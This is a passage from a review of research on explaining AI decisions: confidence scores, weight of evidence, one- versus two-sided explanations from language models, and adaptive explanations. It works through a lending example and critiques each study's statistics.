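In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration…*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found a clearer benefit from confidence scores. The scores helped people calibrate their trust, meaning they relied on the system more when it was more likely to be right, but their decisions did not become more accurate.

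A confidence score can help a user judge when to rely on a system without making her decisions more accurate. Accuracy improves only if she can do better than the system on the cases where it is unsure. In an invented example, a system makes 100 predictions. It is 90% confident in 50 of them and gets 45 right, and 60% confident in the other 50 and gets 30 right. A user follows the confident predictions and makes up her own mind about the other 50, as a designer would want. If she gets 30 of those 50 right, the total is 75, the same as if she had always followed the system. If she gets 40 right, the total is 85.

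A loan applicant, by contrast, can't replace the lender's decision with her own. A confidence score might still help her decide whether to ask for a review, but only if she knows what it measures.

In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) tried to make confidence scores easier to understand by explaining what would change them. Their method applies a contrast to a statistic by answering questions such as "why is the system 70% confident rather than 40%?" It searches for the smallest change to the inputs that would move the confidence past a chosen level without changing the prediction. In one example, the system predicts with 57.8% confidence that a service worker earns less than $50,000. If the same person were a manager, the prediction would stay the same but the confidence would fall to 30.1%.

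Two experiments with 180 people, one about income and one about employees leaving their jobs, tested explanations of a system's confidence. Some people saw counterfactual examples in a table, some saw graphs of how the confidence changed with one feature, and some saw no explanation. Everyone then picked which of three people the system would be most confident about. Compared with no explanation, both kinds improved scores on this task and raised stated trust. Graphs earned more trust than tables in the income experiment, but not significantly more in the employee experiment.

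The advantage over no explanation is less impressive than it sounds, because the group without explanations saw only each person's details and the prediction, not the confidence scores. No group saw the scores without the counterfactuals, so it is unclear whether the counterfactuals added anything to the scores. The experiments also did not test whether people's trust was justified or their decisions improved.

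The explanations themselves caused some mistakes. In the employment experiment, the data gave job levels as numbers, and many people assumed that a higher level always meant higher confidence. This assumption accounted for 39 of the 41 coded errors on questions about categories among people who saw tables, and 21 of the 27 among those who saw graphs.

The score could also mislead people. Le and colleagues calculated it as the difference between the probabilities of the two outcomes, so a confidence of 57.8% means that the system gave its answer a probability of about 79% and the alternative 21%. A user who took 57.8% as the chance that the answer was right would greatly underestimate the probability the system gave it. An assistant should show the 79% or explain what the 57.8% means.

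### Stated confidence in language models

Language models add a new problem, because users infer confidence from the text even when it contains no number. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the confidence measured inside the model. Participants saw answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and judged how likely each one was to be right.

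Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. People were also worse than the models' internal confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the added length did not improve accuracy. Rewording the explanations to match the models' internal confidence made people's estimates more accurate and made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

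This extends the earlier work on confidence scores by showing that a fluent explanation can undo the benefit of a well-calibrated model. It also suggests that designers should control an explanation's length and the certainty of its wording, not just add a percentage at the end. The study's models are outdated, but readers probably still take length as a sign of reliability.

The remedy works only if the model's confidence is informative. In the 2026 audit of AI agents described earlier, GPT-5.6-sol's confidence was barely informative. A user who accepted all its answers in one condition would have had a false trust rate of 21% (26 of 123). Accepting only the answers with at least 90% confidence would have lowered that rate to 19% (22 of 118).

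### Contrast and statistics on the same task

No published experiment seems to compare a full contrastive explanation with a full statistical one on the same task and measure belief, trust and reliance. The closest are by Binns and colleagues and by Dodge and colleagues, where people judged the same kinds of decision with either a counterfactual or group statistics. Both measured perceived fairness and used observers who had nothing at stake. Together they suggest that people generally find the two forms about equally fair, but that a counterfactual may be better at revealing when a decision depended on something it shouldn't have.

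Each form can also be compared with giving no explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues found that contrastive rules made people follow an insulin adviser more often without making their decisions more accurate, while Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores made people more selective about when to rely on the system. A plausible reason is that users can use a score that varies from case to case to spot doubtful answers, whereas a rule such as "the limit is 35%" sounds equally firm whether the system is right or wrong. But the two experiments used different tasks, systems and participants, so their results can't show which form is better.

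Two other experiments combined contrastive and statistical explanations. Maruf and colleagues tested contrastive explanations that used statistics to establish what a person might have expected, and people often preferred these to a bare rule. Le and colleagues used counterfactuals to explain a confidence score. Neither experiment included a group that saw only the statistics, so it is still unknown whether the combination works better than either part alone. The test on refused applicants proposed earlier could settle this if the bank added one group that sees only the default rates and another that sees both the rates and the 35% limit.

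## Setting out rival hypotheses with evidence for and against

An explanation can combine contrast and statistics by setting competing answers side by side and giving the evidence for and against each. Suppose the woman with high debts and 12 years in the same job asks the lender for a human review. The lender's system could show the reviewer its prediction that she would default, with reasons supporting it. Or it could present two hypotheses, that she would repay and that she would default, and use the records of past borrowers to show how strongly her job supports the first and her debts support the second.

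### Miller's proposal

In 2023 Miller, whose survey had made the case for contrastive explanations, proposed that AI systems should support decisions by setting out rival hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, an approach he called evaluative AI. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports that Miller was disappointed by the results of earlier explanation methods and thought the methods did not match how people make decisions. Those methods follow what *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend", in which the system gives an answer and then explains why it is correct.

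Miller drew on work by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, who found that people first narrow their options by intuition and then look for the pros and cons of those that remain. On this view, a medical system should show that diseases A and C are the most likely and give evidence for and against each, instead of stating that the patient has A. The doctor decides which diseases to investigate and when. Miller intended this approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes.

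The proposal suits a doctor or a loan reviewer, who has a decision to make. A refused applicant faces a different decision, whether to contest the refusal. Her rival hypotheses are that the lender has her details right and that it has made a mistake.

### Weight of evidence

To compare hypotheses, a system needs a measure of how strongly each fact supports them. Several of Miller's colleagues use weight of evidence, a measure that the statistician I. J. Good popularised. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted it to explain the predictions of AI systems. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e:

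Weight of evidence = log [P(e given h) ÷ P(e given not h)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and zero means that the evidence makes no difference. The formula comes from Bayes' theorem, applied once to the hypothesis and once to its opposite:

P(h given e) = P(e given h) × P(h) ÷ P(e)

P(not h given e) = P(e given not h) × P(not h) ÷ P(e)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(e) and leaves the odds of the hypothesis:

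Odds after the evidence = odds before × [P(e given h) ÷ P(e given not h)]

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

Log odds after = log odds before + weight of evidence

In the repayment table, 40 of the 80 borrowers who defaulted had high debts (50%), as did 160 of the 920 who repaid (17.4%). High debts were therefore 2.875 times as common among defaulters. Before anyone looks at an applicant's debts, the odds of default are 80 to 920, or about 0.087. For an applicant with high debts, multiplying by 2.875 gives odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4, which is a risk of 20%. In natural logarithms, the same calculation is −2.442 + 1.056 = −1.386.

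This calculation separates two facts that the 20% combines. High debts are evidence for default, but default is still unlikely because few borrowers default. A reviewer who saw only the weight might conclude that the applicant would probably default.

Even professionals find the starting odds difficult. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues watched ten machine-learning practitioners use a tool that showed the starting odds, the weight of each feature and the total. Seven struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, and most ended up ignoring or misusing them, though they could still answer related questions using the charts. Two gave wrong answers because they confused a feature's negative weight with a negative value of the feature.

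End users will probably do better with a sentence than with logarithms: "Half of the people who defaulted had debts as high as yours, compared with about one in six of those who repaid. Even so, 80 of every 100 borrowers with high debts repaid."

### Naming the rival

The formula above compares a hypothesis with everything else that could be true. To compare it with one named rival, h′, the designer replaces "not h":

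Weight for h against h′ = log [P(e given h) ÷ P(e given h′)]

The two versions are the same if there are only two outcomes. But suppose the lender divides the 920 borrowers who repaid into those who paid on time and those who fell behind but caught up.

| | Borrowers | With high debts |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| Repaid late | 120 | 60 (50%) |
| Repaid on time | 800 | 100 (12.5%) |

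High debts are four times as common among defaulters as among people who paid on time, so they are good evidence that an applicant would default rather than pay on time. But they are equally common among defaulters and people who paid late, so the ratio is 1 and the weight of evidence, its logarithm, is 0. The applicant's debts therefore don't help a reviewer who wants to know whether she would default or merely pay late. Lipton's Difference Condition rules out causes shared by both outcomes for the same reason.

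When there are many possible outcomes, comparing each with all the others is tedious, so Alvarez-Melis and colleagues rule out groups of outcomes in stages. For example, they first explain why an illness is viral rather than bacterial, then why it is flu rather than another viral disease. One practitioner said the stages were like a "story of how the prediction was made".

### When pieces of evidence overlap

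An applicant's file contains many facts, and it is tempting to add up their weights. This is correct only if the facts are independent of one another among people who default, and also among people who repay. Otherwise, each new weight has to take account of the evidence already counted:

Total weight = log [P(e₁ given h) ÷ P(e₁ given not h)] + log [P(e₂ given e₁ and h) ÷ P(e₂ given e₁ and not h)]

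The applicant has been in her job for 12 years. Of the 80 borrowers who defaulted, 12 (15%) had been in their jobs that long, compared with 288 of the 920 who repaid (31%), a ratio of 0.479. If we treat employment as independent of debts, we can multiply the 1 to 4 odds of default for people with high debts by 0.479, which gives a risk of 10.7%. The correct calculation uses only people with high debts. Among them, 5 of the 40 defaulters and 45 of the 160 who repaid had long employment, a ratio of 0.444. This gives a risk of 10%, which matches the 5 defaults among the 50 borrowers with both features, so assuming independence adds only 0.7 percentage points to the estimate here.

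Counting items separately does much more harm when they are the same fact. Suppose the file also lists "high monthly repayments", which apply to exactly the same 200 borrowers. Counting both items would multiply the odds by 2.875 twice and put the risk at 42% instead of 20%. The second item should have a weight of zero, since everyone with high debts also has high repayments, whether they default or not. People who count the points for and against by eye can make the same mistake, so a designer should merge such items before displaying them.

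The weights can also depend on the order in which the system counts the evidence. High debts have a ratio of 2.875 if they come first, but 2.667 if employment comes first. The total is the same either way, so only the division between the two facts is arbitrary. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest choosing an order that reflects known relations between the features or, if nobody knows those relations, using a random order or sorting by weight. Their method can also give a single weight to a whole group of features.

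Other researchers want users to be able to adjust the evidence. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) notes that it is unclear how evaluative AI should stay aligned with the user's own reasoning, and suggests letting users annotate, change or add to the evidence. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) represent the whole case as a network of arguments. Each argument has a starting weight and supports or attacks others. In their example, symptoms count for or against diagnoses, which count for or against treatments, and the calculation ranks antivirals and antibiotics equally (0.40 each), ahead of a bronchodilator (0.31). A doctor who disagrees can change a weight or add an argument and see a new ranking.

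These strengths are not probabilities, since every argument in the example starts at a neutral 0.5. Yin and colleagues have not tested the method on users, and they say it is unclear whether small changes in the weights could overturn a ranking. A ranking is also close to a recommendation, although they describe it as the system's preference, not a decision.

### Experiments with evidence for every hypothesis

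In the most favourable experiment, from *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI model's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and the third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

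| | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence only, prediction hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities people gave and the actual outcomes, so lower is better. People who saw evidence for all three prices scored significantly better than both other groups, although the advantage was small. They were also the only group whose agreement with the model depended much on whether it was right. Their agreement differed by 22 points between correct and incorrect predictions, compared with 8 points for people who saw the prediction.

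The middle column shows that hiding the prediction was enough to reduce agreement with wrong answers from 74% to 54%, but it also made people miss much of the good advice. Adding evidence for the rival prices mostly fixed the second problem. No group saw the prediction together with the evidence for all three prices, so the experiment can't show whether hiding the prediction is necessary.

In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence for all the prices mentioned the evidence more often than the others, and some noticed when two prices had about equal support. For one house, all the evidence for "medium" was positive and the evidence against "high" was strong. Everyone in that group chose "medium", but the price was high. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence. If the model is badly mistaken, showing its evidence for every answer doesn't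 reveal the mistake.

Kornowicz found no such benefit. In that experiment, 375 people in Germany used 20 characteristics, such as age, education and working hours, to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Accurate estimates could earn them a bonus of up to £6. The evaluative AI group had to click to see the evidence for or against, as Miller's proposal implies.

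| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but the evaluative AI group had the worst average score, not far from the 0.25 that people would get by always answering 50%. Only 63% of the group opened the evidence in every round. The rest were using evaluative AI as Miller intended, since he wanted people to choose what to look at, but they could hardly benefit from evidence they had not seen.

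The form also had little room to help in this task. With only two possible answers, evidence against a high income is evidence for a low one, so there were no other rivals to compare. The model's own score was 0.178, not much better than the 0.200 of people working alone, and with only four estimates per person, the scores are noisy. This result gives reason to doubt that evaluative AI helps in general, but it doesn't refute what Le and colleagues found with three prices.

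*A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025) used a ship's possible destinations as the hypotheses. Goal recognition means inferring what someone is trying to do from their actions so far. For example, a car passing the turning for the petrol station is evidence against the petrol station and for the supermarket further on. In each of six scenarios, 275 participants watched a ship that might be fishing illegally, estimated where it was heading and decided whether to send the Coast Guard. One group saw the system's prediction with probabilities, one saw the prediction without them, and one saw only the strongest evidence for and against each destination. The system was again wrong half the time.

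On the destination task, people shown evidence for and against did worse than people shown a plain prediction in three scenarios, including both simple ones, and better in the other three. They did significantly better than people shown predictions with probabilities in only one scenario. Results for the Coast Guard decision were mixed. On the destination task, the group shown evidence for and against followed wrong predictions less often but also rejected more right ones. They found the system less predictable than the other groups did, and rated its explanations less satisfying than those that came with a plain prediction. Alshehri and colleagues conclude that showing evidence for and against suits complex cases. This is plausible, but the support for it depends heavily on the comparison group.

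### How much evidence people demand

A recommendation may affect judgement even when it doesn't affect accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. The AI was right 70% of the time. Some participants had no help. Others got a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation or with tools for exploring alternatives. Others could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

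Accuracy was about the same in every group, so Benk and Miller looked at how much evidence people needed before they said that a theme was present:

Threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of real themes that people accepted, the false alarm rate is the share of false themes they accepted, and z converts each share to a standard scale. A threshold of zero is neutral, and a higher one means people want more evidence before they say yes. All three kinds of recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with no AI, a significant change. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant.

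Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, and in a criminal investigation it could mean more false accusations. But participants without AI had a threshold of about 1.16, which means they were very reluctant to say yes, and the recommendations moved the threshold closer to neutral. The estimates of 0.09 and 0.19 are close together, each with a standard error of 0.06, so it is not clear that exploring evidence has a different effect from seeing a plain recommendation. A more useful finding for designers is that tools for exploring alternatives did not prevent the shift when people also saw a recommendation.

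### Two-sided explanations from language models

A language model can write a case for and against an answer without calculating any weights. This approach is much easier to build, but the strength of each case depends on how the model writes it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested such explanations with 80 people, 16 in each of five groups. Each person judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check, and half were false.

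People judged 59% of the claims correctly with no help and 74% with an explanation from ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5). With ten Wikipedia passages, like those a search engine might provide, they judged 73% correctly but took two and a half times as long. The results differed greatly depending on whether ChatGPT was right or wrong.

| | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
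|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Search passages | 79% | 54% |

When the one-sided explanation was wrong, people's accuracy was 35%, which is worse than chance. Showing both sides raised it to 56%, but lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% when ChatGPT's answer was right. Overall, two-sided explanations did not significantly outperform the search passages on either kind of claim. The model is now several generations old, so the study is better evidence of how people respond to convincing errors than of how often a current assistant makes them.

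Palod and colleagues tested a newer model on harder questions. They showed high-school graduates physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

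| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |

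People who saw a model's reasoning trace, the text it generates while working towards its answer, were as accurate as people who saw a two-sided explanation. Those who saw the trace accepted more right answers, while those who saw the two-sided explanation accepted fewer wrong ones.

The results are too uncertain to support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each group gave about 200 judgements and accepted between 110 and 132 answers. With two-sided explanations, about 45 of 110 accepted answers were wrong, compared with 52 of 110 for people who saw no explanation. A rough 95% interval for this change in false trust runs from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of 7. The 3-point difference from one-sided explanations is uncertain by about 12 points either way. The true intervals are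 wider, because each person gave eight answers and one person's answers tend to be similar.

The paper reports no significance tests for these differences. It also states that traces and one-sided explanations raised false trust compared with no explanation, but the table shows that false trust was highest with no explanation. Traces and one-sided explanations did raise the share of answers that people accepted.

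The most promising result is that people accepted 46.9% of wrong answers with two-sided explanations and 58.0% with one-sided ones, but even this 11-point difference could be due to chance. Researchers would need about 110 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain in accuracy as large as the one over no explanation, and more than 1,000 per group for the 2-point gain over one-sided explanations. Si and colleagues found a larger, statistically significant effect on wrong answers, which makes a real reduction in overreliance more likely. Neither experiment shows that people judge better overall with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones.

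### Invented arguments and false balance

A language model told to argue both sides of a claim will usually produce an argument for each, even if one side has no merit. Si and colleagues give the example of a false claim that Joe Torre "ranks third all-time" among baseball managers by number of wins. The source passage ranked him fifth. The argument against the claim cited this correctly, but the argument for it repeated that he was third, and some participants believed it.

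In an example from Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer was that someone might misapply the symmetry rule, forget a factor of one half or get a sign wrong. A student could make these mistakes, but that isn't evidence that the model did. A reader who can't check the working can't tell whether it made them.

A designer can reduce the problem by letting the model leave a side empty. In the study by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT sometimes said a claim was true even when the researchers had asked it to argue the opposite. In about 27% of the participants' explanations of their judgements, both sides had reached the same answer, which the participant could adopt. An instruction such as "if the record contains no evidence for this side, say so" would give readers that clue more often. Each argument should also point to a fact in the file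 that the reader can check.

False balance can occur even when every argument is true. The two sides in the experiment by Palod and colleagues had the same word limit, so a strong case and a weak one could look alike. The loan reviewer would have the same trouble with one point on each side: high debts for default, long employment against it. That looks like an even contest, but only 5 of the 50 borrowers with both features defaulted. Weight of evidence avoids this if the system displays the strength of each point and the starting odds. A fair summary would be:

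"Of 1,000 past borrowers, 80 defaulted. Debts this high are evidence for default, because 50% of those who defaulted had them, compared with 17% of those who repaid. This long in a job is evidence against default, because 15% of those who defaulted had been in their jobs this long, compared with 31% of those who repaid. Of the 50 borrowers with both features, 5 defaulted."

The last sentence comes close to a recommendation, which Miller wanted to avoid. Without it, though, the reviewer would have to combine the evidence herself, which most people do badly.

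### Effort

Studies differ on whether reading the evidence for several answers takes longer than reading one answer. Benk and Miller's participants took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with evidence alone and 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation. Kornowicz found a difference of about 10 seconds, but no difference in how demanding people found the task. Le and colleagues found no difference in time, perhaps because all their groups had evidence to read. Alshehri and colleagues found that people were faster with evidence for and against than with a prediction and its probabilities. They suspect that people looked only for support for what they already thought instead of evaluating every option.

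An extra 20 seconds matters little to a loan reviewer. The greater risk is that people skip the evidence, as more than a third of Kornowicz's evaluative AI group did at least once. Showing the main points on each side by default, and the details only on request, gives users slightly less freedom but makes them more likely to see both sides.

### When the AI is wrong half the time

The studies led by Le, Alshehri and Palod all used an AI that was wrong half the time by design. This prevents an explanation that only persuades people to agree with the AI from looking helpful, but it also favours any form of explanation that makes people more sceptical.

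In Si and colleagues' experiment, showing both sides lowered people's accuracy by 14 points when ChatGPT was right and raised it by 21 when ChatGPT was wrong. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right 60% of the time, these effects would cancel out (14 × 0.6 = 21 × 0.4). ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so one-sided explanations led to more correct judgements overall. The same calculation is possible for two of the other experiments.

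| | Showing the rival evidence gives more right answers if the AI is right less than | If the AI is right 90% of the time, an accepted error must cost at least this many times as much as a rejected right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 60% | 6 |
| Palod and colleagues | 64% | 5 |
| Le and colleagues | 76% | 3 |

The row for Le and colleagues is a best case, because it assumes that everyone who disagreed with a wrong prediction chose the right price from the other two. All the figures compare the form with a one-sided explanation or a recommendation, and are subject to the uncertainty of the experiments. People might also become less sceptical if the AI were rarely wrong.

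The last column matters most for serious decisions. If a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis, the patient may die, while rejecting a right one may lead only to another test. When one error is so much worse than the other, two-sided explanations could be worthwhile even if they reduce the total number of right answers, though they probably aren't for a film recommendation.

The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided explanation depends on how often the AI is right about the answers people will review. The lender's reviewer sees only the refusals, and only 20% of the system's predictions of default are right. That is far below every break-even point in the table, so the reviewer needs the case against the prediction as well as the case for it. The system's 80% accuracy across all borrowers would favour a one-sided explanation, but that figure includes borrowers whose cases the reviewer never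 sees.

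## Adapting the form to the user automatically

The loan reviewer needs the case for and against a refusal, while an applicant who plans to reapply needs to know what to change. A bank could write one template for each role, but people in the same role also differ in what they want, know and trust. Some researchers are therefore building assistants that choose or reword the explanation for each user. Such an assistant helps only if different users need different explanations and it can tell those users apart often enough, and there is little evidence yet for either condition.

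### What a system can adapt to

| The system adapts to | How it can find out | Possible effect in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| The question | A language model sorts the user's words into a category | "How can I get approved?" brings up the 35% limit |
| Role and expertise | The user picks a profile, or the designer assigns one | The reviewer sees default rates, and the applicant sees her own debts |
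| Cognitive traits | The user fills in a short questionnaire | Someone who enjoys working through problems gets more detail |
| Current trust | The user rates it, or the system guesses from past choices | A reviewer who accepts everything sees reasons for doubt |
| Earlier turns and feedback | The system stores the conversation | The assistant doesn't repeat the list of debts |

The user's role is the easiest thing to find out, because the bank usually knows whether it is dealing with an employee or a customer. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, distinguish four roles: developers, operators who use the system's output (such as loan officers), validators who audit it, and the subjects of its decisions. They recommend counterfactuals for the last three. But they point out that one person can have several roles, and the bank can't tell from an applicant's role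 whether she wants to contest the refusal or reapply.

Much of the support for adapting explanations comes from theory and interviews. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, make adaptivity one of five requirements for explanations written by generative AI. They based the requirements on earlier research and on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, but did not test whether adapting an explanation helps users.

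### MetaExplainer

Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025), in *MetaExplainer*, built a system that goes from a user's question to a finished explanation in three stages:

1. **Decompose.** A language model restates the question in logical form, picking out details such as a patient's age, and names the type of explanation that would answer it.
2. **Delegate.** The program looks up that type in the Explanation Ontology to find a suitable technical method, then runs the method on the prediction model.
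3. **Synthesise.** A language model turns the output into text, following a template for the type.

One test question concerned diabetes in a 55-year-old man with a body mass index (BMI) of 18. The first stage chose a "rationale" explanation, which gives the reasons for a prediction. The second ran a method that finds rules, and the third produced text explaining that the model predicts no diabetes for a BMI of 32.25 or less and diabetes for a BMI above 37.05. The text also included a statement that no past patient matched the description. None could have, because the data cover only women. The text instead summarised some other records, 30% of which were of people with diabetes, and a reader could easily mistake that figure for the man's own risk.

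MetaExplainer supports five types of explanation: case-based, contrastive, counterfactual, data and rationale. It doesn't support statistical explanations, although the ontology includes them. An applicant who asks how often similar borrowers default would therefore get a different type of explanation.

The system's best-known result is a score of 59% for restating questions. This is an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the output was correct, here 55.9%) with recall (how much of the correct content the output included, here 62.6%):

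F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 59%

The score covers the logical restatement, not the choice of explanation type. The model chose the right type for 27 of 53 test questions (51%).

| Type the question called for | Questions | Recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 3 | 3 |
| Rationale | 12 | 11 |
| Contextual | 6 | 4 |
| Data | 13 | 8 |
| Case-based | 14 | 1 |
| Contrastive | 5 | 0 |

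The numbers are small, and the language models date from 2024, so a current model would probably do better. But another language model wrote the questions, and real users may word theirs less clearly. Even a perfect classifier would identify only the type of question, which often isn't enough to tell what the user's purpose is.

The last stage also had problems, with the written explanations scoring 25% on an automatic measure of whether the source material supports the text. The 70% faithfulness reported in the abstract is for the output of one technical method before the language model put it into words.

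Twenty students and researchers who work with AI each rated 15 explanations. More than 90% responded positively on trust and curiosity, but Chari and colleagues counted neutral answers as positive. Even by that count, only a third were confident in MetaExplainer or liked using it for decisions. No participants saw a fixed form of explanation for comparison, so the study can't show whether choosing the type of explanation helped.

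### Changing only the wording

Other systems give every user the same findings and adapt how they present them. *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) tries three explanation methods on each case and selects one by technical measures, such as how stable its results are. A language model then writes up the result for a machine-learning engineer, an expert in the subject or a non-technical user. Average satisfaction was between 3.7 and 4.1 out of 5 for each method, but a language model simulating the users gave the ratings, so they are no evidence of what people would think.

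Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026), in *PONTE*, replace fixed profiles with four settings between 0 and 1: how technical the text is, how long, how deep its analysis goes and how much it advises on what to do next. The settings start at values typical of the user's role. When the user comments on an explanation, a language model turns the comment into a requested change between −1 and 1 for each setting:

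New setting = old setting + 0.2 × requested change

Suppose the advice setting is 0.5 and the loan applicant says, "Just tell me what to do." If the model classifies this as a request for +1, the setting rises to 0.7 and the next version contains more practical steps.

Before the user sees a version of the text, a program compares the numbers in it with the original output and checks that it mentions every factor that would have to change. If something is wrong or missing, the language model tries again. On loan data, these checks raised the share of texts with correct numbers from 96–99% to 100%, and the share that mentioned every factor from 88–91% to 98%. The checks don't cover every claim the text might make about causes. The advice setting changes content as well as style, because a text that only describes the refusal leaves out information an applicant needs to reapply.

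Seventeen people judged the style of PONTE's explanations, and their judgements mostly matched the intended settings. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) reports a similar test with explanations of plans in construction and agriculture. Participants identified the intended reader of 49.8% of the construction explanations and 62.4% of the agricultural ones. Explanations for non-experts were the hardest to recognise; in construction, participants identified 36.7% of them. These tests can show that a language model follows instructions about style, but they don't measure whether readers understand more when the style suits them.

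*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) designed explanations of fake-review detection around what users believe about the task. People rated them well above highlighted words on all six measures, including understandability and satisfaction. But the study didn't compare them with ordinary written explanations, so the higher ratings could come from the written format rather than the attention to users' beliefs.

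### Adapting through conversation

In a conversation, users can do much of the adapting themselves by asking another question when an answer is unhelpful. TalkToModel, an early conversational system by Dylan Slack and colleagues, turns typed questions into instructions for explanation methods and replies in plain language. According to Chari and colleagues, it supports contrastive, counterfactual and data explanations and can report the system's performance, but its rules limit the questions it can handle. Corrales and colleagues report that most clinicians and machine-learning professionals preferred TalkToModel to a conventional dashboard.

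*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) also compared a conversational assistant with a dashboard. The assistant improved users' understanding and raised their trust, but both groups clearly relied on the AI too much. The researchers suspect that both interfaces made people think they understood the system more deeply than they did.

A stricter test compares an assistant with fixed text that answers common questions. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to predict bicycle rentals with the help of a deliberately flawed model. For example, it predicted more rentals in high winds. Everyone saw charts of how the model used each factor. One group could also question an assistant based on a language model, while the other had written questions and answers. Neither group had this extra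 help in the final test.

Participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. The two groups predicted equally well, and they did about equally well at answering questions about the model and finding its errors. With roughly 21 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so conversation may still have a moderate benefit. Many participants also made little use of the help.

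A system that remembers earlier conversations could adapt further, but it is easy to mistake the effects of repeated use for those of personalisation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Some models drew on earlier conversations, some on a survey the user had filled in, and some on neither. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use, not personalisation. Without the models that used neither source, the researchers could have attributed those changes to personalisation.

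### Cognitive traits

The trait that researchers have studied most in this context is need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The evidence is inconsistent on whether it is a good guide to how much explanation to give. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes two experiments by Millecamp and colleagues on music recommendations. In the first, explanations made people with a low need for cognition more confident in their playlists and people with a high need less confident. The second found no such effect, perhaps because the explanations were always visible, whereas people in the first had to open them.

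In their own experiment, Cau and Spano measured need for cognition in 288 people with a six-item questionnaire and split them at the median. Each participant approved or rejected eight loan applications, either alone, with an AI prediction, or with a prediction and one of four kinds of explanation: similar cases, feature weights, a rule or counterfactuals. Among people who saw explanations, those with a high need for cognition were no more accurate than the others (p = 0.78) and found the task no easier (p = 0.47). Both groups ranked the explanation as more important to their decisions than the AI's prediction, confidence or accuracy.

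This counts against using the trait to predict who will do well with explanations. But a designer needs to know whether the two groups do best with different kinds of explanation, which could be true even if their average scores are equal. Cau and Spano's main tests did not settle this because they compared the groups' overall results.

Their participants also rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature weights, although they showed some sign of improving accuracy (p = 0.015, just missing the study's threshold of 0.01). An assistant that learned from ratings of clarity might therefore drop a form that was helping. Vineis and colleagues cite a warning by Nimmo and colleagues that personal traits can become a "rabbit hole" and that designers should focus on broad roles.

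### Current trust

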